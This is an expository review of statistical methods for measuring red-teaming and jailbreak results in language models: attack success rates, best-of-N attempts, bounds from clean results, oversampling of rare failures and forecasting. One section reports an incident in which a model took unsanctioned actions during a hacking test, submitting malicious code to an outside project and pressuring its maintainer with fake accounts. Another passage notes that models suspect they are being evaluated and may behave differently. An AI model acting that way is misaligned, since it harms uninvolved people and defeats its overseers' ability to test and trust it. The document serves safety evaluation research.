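An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts, under a stated procedure and budget, that produce an output judged harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates instead give the share of *goals* achieved, where a goal is a harmful request and the tester may have made many attempts at each one.

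If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *h*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*

With *h* at 1%, this is 1% for a single attempt, 39% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392.

The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 2% of attempts against model A succeed for every goal, while attempts against model B always succeed for a tenth of the goals and never for the rest. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is 2% for A and 10% for B. With 50 attempts per goal, the share of goals achieved at least once is 64% for A and still 10% for B. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires knowing how the chances of success vary across goals. In experiments with Llama 2, an open model from 2023, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% under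 most settings, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts was much higher under some of those settings than others.

The reported success rate also depends on how testers combine their attempts. A team that tries ten prompt templates on every goal could report the share of goals that at least one template achieved, or the success rate of the best single template, which can't be higher than that share. If the team picks the best template on the same goals it uses to report the result, the winner's curse will inflate that template's rate.

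### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under an old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but their difference doesn't show which treatment is better. They argue that a comparison of attack success rates is sound when it meets two conditions. First, comparing the quantities that the rates estimate must be able to support the claim, a condition they call conceptual coherence. Second, the rates must be valid measurements of those quantities.

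One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, in which the new method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used the most promising one, but had generated only one response with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would almost always count as a success for the new method and almost never for the rival. The new method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these figures.

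A jailbreaking method's apparent advantage can mostly disappear when the baseline gets a similar number of attempts. Another study tested 17 methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, and the best scored 88% against a smaller Llama 2 model. The study's baseline, which sent each unaltered request once, scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times, 83% of the requests produced a harmful response at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the best method may have added very little.

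That study's 160 "harmful" requests were also questionable. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered the ten requests about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered two clearly acceptable and seven borderline, so the study's reported success rate of over 80% in this category is poor evidence of unsafe behavior. Success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult content requests were easier.

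A judge's errors can also make equally harmful models look different. Suppose two models each give a harmful response half the time. On the first model's outputs, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. On the second model's outputs, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. In one real comparison, a simple rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, with rates of 64% and 36%.

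Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red-teaming that only tries to show that a failure is possible.

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, puts an upper bound on how often a model produces harmful output on similar prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates this bound in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, as the main example. If a model produces harmful output on a share *p* of such prompts, and the results are independent, the chance of seeing none in 520 is (1 − *p*)^520. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, so a clean result on 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.) A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the test 59% of the time.

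The bound applies to inputs like those tested, under the same procedure and judge. As Kaur notes, it doesn't bound the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links deployment to the test, because the model could fail mainly on inputs that the test almost never includes. One such assumption is that the model fails no more often in deployment than on the test, but this was false for the successor model with the new web tool in the earlier example.

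### How far a result should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate with an acceptable one half as large. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 520 prompts, the ratios are

- no harmful outputs: (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77
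- exactly one harmful output: 2 × (0.999/0.9995)^519 ≈ 1.54

Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result and a 61% chance after one harmful output, so neither result should change their mind much.

The strength of the evidence depends on how common the harm is. If the higher rate is *p* and the test has *n* prompts, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about −*np*/2 for a clean result and ln 2 − *np*/2 for a single failure. These are equally far from zero when *np* = ln 2, which for 520 prompts means a rate of 0.133%. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. Below it, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean sheet, and above it the clean sheet is stronger:

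| Higher rate (the other is half as large) | Clean result in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | favors the lower rate 13.7 to 1 | favors the lower rate 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | favors the lower rate 3.7 to 1 | favors the lower rate 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | favors the lower rate 1.3 to 1 | favors the higher rate 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | favors the lower rate 1.03 to 1 | favors the higher rate 1.9 to 1 |

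In the top two rows, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate, for example, would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. A clean result and a single failure support different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Kaur's statement that a clean result can outweigh a reproduced failure is correct for this pair of hypotheses, but it concerns how often the model fails. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced failure shows that it can, and a clean result adds almost no evidence.

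Kaur also calculates that shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review had 2,100 questions, so existing benchmarks are big enough to give useful evidence about common failures but much too small for rare ones.

### Clustered prompts

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, although benchmark builders often write many versions of a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

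1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153. Dividing 3 by 153 raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%.

Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. With the same family size and correlation, the bound under that model is about 1.2%, and clustering at least doubles the bound under either method.

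Repeated responses to one prompt are also clustered. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts got a harmful response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that would get a harmful response in five samples. A user receives only one response, however, and the rate per response can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

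### What a failed campaign shows

Skilled red-teamers adapt each prompt to the last answer, so Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. A hundred messages from one expert share the same ideas and mistakes. If the expert overlooked a weakness at the start, the other 99 messages may never test it. A second trial would start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and use nothing from the earlier campaign.

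One campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Let *q₁* be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q₀* the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is

(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)

If *q₁* is 90% and *q₀* is 10%, one failed campaign favors the safe hypothesis 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio when the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

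If *q₁* and *q₀* are both 90%, the ratio is exactly 1. The campaign fails one time in ten whether or not the model is safe, so a failure is no evidence that the model is safe. The ratio for a success, *q₁*/*q₀*, is also 1, so a success isn't evidence either. This could happen if the campaign's goals were harmless requests that every good model should answer, or if its judge flagged almost everything. A small difference between the rates provides only weak evidence. With *q₁* at 90% and *q₀* at 85%, five failed campaigns in a row favor the safe hypothesis by only 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single failure when the rates are 90% and 10%.

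An attack success rate alone can't distinguish these procedures. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the red team first runs its procedure against a model known to have the weakness. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their red teams do against them. Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. The positive control may also overstate the procedure's power if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and behaves differently.

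### How far benchmarks are from ordinary chats

Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either reflects deployment.

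The difference from ordinary chats is unsurprising, because requests about crime resemble each other more than they resemble questions about homework and cooking. It also doesn't show how large the bias is, which depends on whether the over-represented prompts are the ones the model fails on. Ordinary chats may also be the wrong comparison. Kaur points out that deployed models face deliberate attacks too, and that a benchmark could be unlike ordinary traffic but similar to attack traffic, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more important than enlarging the benchmarks.

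### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The strongest argument for extrapolating from red-team results is that attackers seek out inputs on which a model fails rather than sampling from ordinary traffic. What matters then is the highest chance of success an attacker can reach within a given budget. A deliberate search for failures is the right kind of test for this, whereas even a perfectly weighted average over traffic measures the wrong quantity.

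If a red team succeeds, an attacker with the same access and at least as much skill and time could probably succeed too. But a better attacker might succeed where a red team failed, so a clean result extends to real attackers only if the red team's search was at least as good as theirs. Showing this requires evidence about the testers' skill, knowledge of the system and effort.

The number of attempts matters even when attackers and testers are equally skilled. After 520 clean attempts, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 0.57%. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 clean attempts, or 58 for each one the attacker can make. Attackers who learn from their failures would do better than this calculation assumes. Attackers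 can also share what works, so the first success by any of them may matter more than a typical attacker's success rate.

If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the next one succeeds is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 independent campaigns, all of which fail. A strong result from a positive control can make a few failed campaigns persuasive, but they still don't establish a low bound on the attacker's success rate.

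Testers can compensate for limited skill by making the attack easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to give models open internet access and switch off some of the developers' safeguards during its hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the aim was to reflect what a capable human attacker could do and to measure the models' maximum capability. A clean result under these conditions is more reassuring than one with the safeguards on, but a success may overstate the danger from the public product, because an attacker would also have to defeat its safeguards.

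### Replays of a real incident

AISI's incident began as one of these tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs the models took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these ten were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model.

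That rate applies to an unusual setting. In some runs, a configuration error had led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public site that later agents found and used. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behavior was in other contexts.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation without internet access, starting from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code. They then added clarifications, indicating for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They tested nine levels, from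 no clarifications to 16, and let the model continue 25 times at each.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of the 25 replays. The replays therefore make it very unlikely that the original step was a fluke. They put the chance of continuing from this starting point at 89% or more, with 95% confidence. They don't estimate how often the model would get there. The chance that a fresh run ends in this attack is

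(chance of reaching the starting point) × (chance of continuing from it)

and the replays measure only the last factor. If one run in 43 reaches the starting point, a replay rate of 100% means that about 2% of runs end in the attack. If one in a million does, the replay rate is the same, but the attack is one in a million.

Replays are much better at measuring the effect of a change. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. Nothing else had changed, so the added section caused the drop, however rare the situation may be. The size of the effect could differ in another scenario.

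Comparisons between models are less straightforward because every run in the main set of replays began with a history that Mythos 5 had produced. Across the ten models in that set, 42% of runs continued the attack. The other models' results show what they do when they take over a half-finished attack, which some of them might never have started. The comparison is unfair in the same way as a test filtered against one model, except that here the other models start from Mythos 5's mistakes.

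Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behavior extended beyond the original incident. Each scenario started after several failed attempts at a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in between 0.3% and 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, nor did GPT-5.5 in 500. If all the runs were independent, the upper bounds on these two models' rates would be about 1% and 0.6%. But each model faced the same 100 scenarios several times, and if repeated runs of a scenario always ended the same way, both bounds would be about 3%.

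Even these bounds cover only scenarios of this kind, and the two clean results have different weaknesses. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the scope of the task or possible harm, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is due to this suspicion.

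AISI again selected on failure in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), where some follow-up results come from the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra attacked much less often when the instructions made the limits of the task explicit. Part of any drop from the early tests would be regression to the mean, so the attack rate under the explicit instructions should be compared with the rate in fresh runs under the original ones.

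Searching a very large collection of runs gives a far lower figure, but it isn't a deployment rate either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in separate incidents. The scan found the four cases Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate below one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model without it could not fail in this way.

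## Estimating and forecasting rare failures by deliberate oversampling

Scanning 481 million transcripts to find four failures is inefficient. Evaluators can instead deliberately make failures more common and still get an unbiased estimate of the true rate, if they know how much more common each failure became. This is much easier for a model's outputs than for its inputs. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so evaluators can compute a response's weight exactly, but nobody knows how probable a given prompt is in deployment.

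### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who draws 500 responses will see no harmful answers about 95% of the time. Suppose the evaluator also has an altered version of the model that is 2,000 times as likely to write each of those harmful answers, so that 20% of its responses are harmful. Of 500 responses from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. The evaluator weights each one by 1/2,000, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is therefore 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

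Angell and colleagues applied this method, importance sampling over outputs, to five small open models. They changed each model's internal activations so that it refused less often, then brought the altered version closer to the real model by blending the two models' probabilities for each next word and by switching to the real model after the opening of the response. They tried many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the queries and kept the one that came closest to the ideal sampling model, which would write only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the real model does. They then drew up to 1,000 responses to each query, had an automatic judge label them, and averaged the weights, counting harmless responses as zero.

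Letting the real model take over helps because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word), and every ratio after the takeover is 1. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the example above, where every harmful answer has the same weight, 500 samples would be as precise as 1.25 million ordinary ones. Real weights vary, which reduces the gain, but a comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples couldn't have shown a gain that large anyway.

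The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures because the winner's curse also affects its reference values. It leaves out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore included only if those samples contain a failure, and its measured rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate.

The ordinary samples are informative in their own right. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak added, and compared one greedy response, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, with 10,000 random ones:

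| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% of queries |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting toward the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, so that figure isn't a failure rate. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would make 63% of queries look unsafe for a model that never fails. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74.0%, since the result for Olmo-3-7B with the same judge was only 17.9%, but they could explain some of it. Importance sampling can't correct them because it uses the same judge.

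### Failures that the altered model misses

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model can fail on a prompt in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The altered version fails in the first way 20% of the time and in the second way only once in a million. In a run of 1,000 samples, the evaluator will see about 200 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is half the true rate. In about one run in 1,000, a failure of the second kind will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to about 10%. These rare high estimates make the average over all runs correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low by half. An evaluator can't detect the problem from a typical run, because all the failures in it have the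 same weight.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat this as a central difficulty. They train the altered version to fail more often while penalizing it for departing from the real model, and they strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven. They warn that evenly distributed weights can't show that the altered version covers failures it has never produced.

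Yang and colleagues tested their method on very rare events, mostly ones whose probability they could also calculate another way, such as the appearance of a particular token. The real model gives that token some probability at every step, even when it picks another, so they could add up these probabilities instead of waiting for the token to appear. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. The probability of harmful behavior usually can't be checked this way, so it's hard to know how well this result carries over.

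Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, the average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. In the first two categories, however, the altered version gave harmful responses less often than the real model did (2.3% against 2.6%, and 1.9% against 3.8%). The oversampling had evidently failed, so the errors may reflect poor settings more than a flaw in the method, though other users of the method could also choose poor settings.

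Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the real model. It generates many responses at once, pauses at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others. If it copies a response with a weight of 1/1,000 ten times, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the total doesn't change and the estimate stays unbiased. The method's errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. In another test, on a small model that writes children's stories, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

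Sampling from the real model is also safer if the definition of a failure may change. On the story model, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3% under the original definition of a toxic story. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition and reused the same samples, that method's estimate was 58% too low, because the altered version of the model had concentrated on the worst stories. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' own method stayed within about 2%.

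### Differences between prompts

These estimates all assume a fixed prompt, so only the model's output is random. The deployment failure rate also depends on which prompts users send, and sampling more outputs from one prompt does not reduce that uncertainty. In the worked example, random sampling needed about 333,000 inputs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true failure rate. An evaluator who knew the exact failure rate on each sampled input would still need about 44,000 inputs, because only one input in 1,000 is hard.

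Small differences in wording also affect the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 of their queries 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. The meaning generally stayed the same, but the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

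The worst of 25 estimates will usually be too high, so the researchers checked by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings. The effect is therefore real, but the 61% describes the worst wordings, not typical ones. If one of 25 equally common wordings fails 10% of the time and the others never do, the overall failure rate for that request is 0.4%, and a test with a single wording would most likely find no failures.

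### Oversampling the inputs

The same method can in principle find rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this with three tiny models of one, two and four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from a stated distribution, such as hexadecimal characters or tokens common in Python code. They estimated how often a particular token would come out, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs.

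Importance sampling used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for oversampling them. Another approach extrapolated from the model's internal states on random inputs. It split each state into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them across samples. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

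However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that for the rarest tokens the search often finds none, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, a method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice.

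Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method as long as the evaluator can compute the weights. They could compute the weights because they had defined the input distribution themselves.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation are in a better position because they can estimate the probability of each traffic situation they simulate. They can describe a situation with quantities such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and fit a statistical model of these quantities to recordings of real traffic.

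Suppose the traffic model implies that another driver cuts in dangerously close once in 10,000 trips, and the engineers make this happen in half of their simulated trips. Each of those trips gets a weight of 0.0002. If the car crashes in 5% of these trips, close cut-ins add 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.0002, or five crashes per million trips, to the estimated crash rate. The result depends heavily on the traffic model. If drivers actually cut in like this once in 1,000 trips, that figure is ten times too low.

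Prompts are much harder to model. Yang and colleagues calculate that the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of only ten tokens. Most prompts of more than a few words will appear in a company's logs once or never, so the company can't estimate their probabilities by counting. No two traffic situations are identical either, but a slightly shorter gap between cars usually makes a crash only slightly more likely, so engineers can interpolate between the situations they have recorded. The rewording results suggest that interpolating between prompts is unsafe, because changing a few words can make a failure thousands of times more likely.

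Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution with a second language model, which could assign a probability to each prompt. Its errors would multiply from token to token and would be hardest to detect for the rare prompts that matter most. Attackers also change their prompts in response to the model, whereas other drivers rarely look for ways to make a self-driving car crash.

An evaluator with access to traffic can avoid the problem by sampling real prompts from the logs with known inclusion probabilities, as Pinterest's system does, and then oversampling bad outputs for each prompt. This method still gives no information about kinds of prompts that are missing from the logs.

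### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

A company that can test 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior in question. They convert this to a score,

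*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and assume that among the highest scores, the share *S(ψ)* of prompts scoring above *ψ* follows

log *S(ψ)* = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* for the worst one by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the 1-in-100 prompt and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 prompt. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the 1-in-10,000 prompt and 10⁻¹ for the 1-in-100,000 prompt. An evaluator who never saw the model fail during testing can therefore forecast a prompt that elicits the failure one time in ten.

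Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

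Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full responses and checked for a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for such measurements.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst case among new queries, with good results. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to making the forecast and 70% to checking it. Rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups, so the result shows that the method can forecast new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting new requests.

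The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the deployment distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. A hard-case set violates the assumption from the start. If a red team saves only the ten highest-scoring prompts out of 1,000, anyone who mistakes those ten for the whole sample will treat the top prompt as a 1-in-10 case instead of a 1-in-1,000 case and forecast far too much risk.

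Forecasts can be wrong even when the test is drawn from the right distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

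Noise in the fitted line tends to make forecasts too high, so Schwarzer and Niekum attribute underestimates to the shape of the tail, particularly to rare kinds of prompts missing from the test. The ten highest test scores contain no information about such prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

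### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also repeat one request until it works. After 100 attempts, a request with a 10% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly have succeeded, but one with a 0.1% chance has a 90% chance of having failed every time. The most resistant requests make up more and more of those that remain, so the share of requests that have never succeeded falls more and more slowly.

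Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the result of many attempts from a few. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If *A(n)* is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts, then for large numbers of attempts

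1 − *A(N)* ≈ [1 − *A(n)*] × (*n*/*N*)^α.

When more requests have success probabilities close to zero, α is smaller and *A* rises more slowly. If 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual calculation had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000. For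 one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the new method predicted a share of 89.4% and the usual one predicted 77.2%, while the true share was 92.6%.

The average makes the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because in several of the 12 combinations nearly every request succeeded within 1,000 attempts, which left little room for error. The predictions also extended only from 100 attempts to 1,000. Predictions over a longer range can be too high, because the Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to answer 5% of the requests, for example, the share that succeed can't exceed 95%, but the prediction will keep rising toward 100%.

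*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that a scaled Beta distribution is a good fit for the success rates of several leading models on 159 harmful prompts. An exception to the general pattern was Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, which lacked the usual concentration of very resistant prompts and didn't follow the same curve. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge. If a team first removes the requests that a model reliably refuses, α will be too high for the original set, and the forecast will overstate how quickly repeated attempts succeed there.
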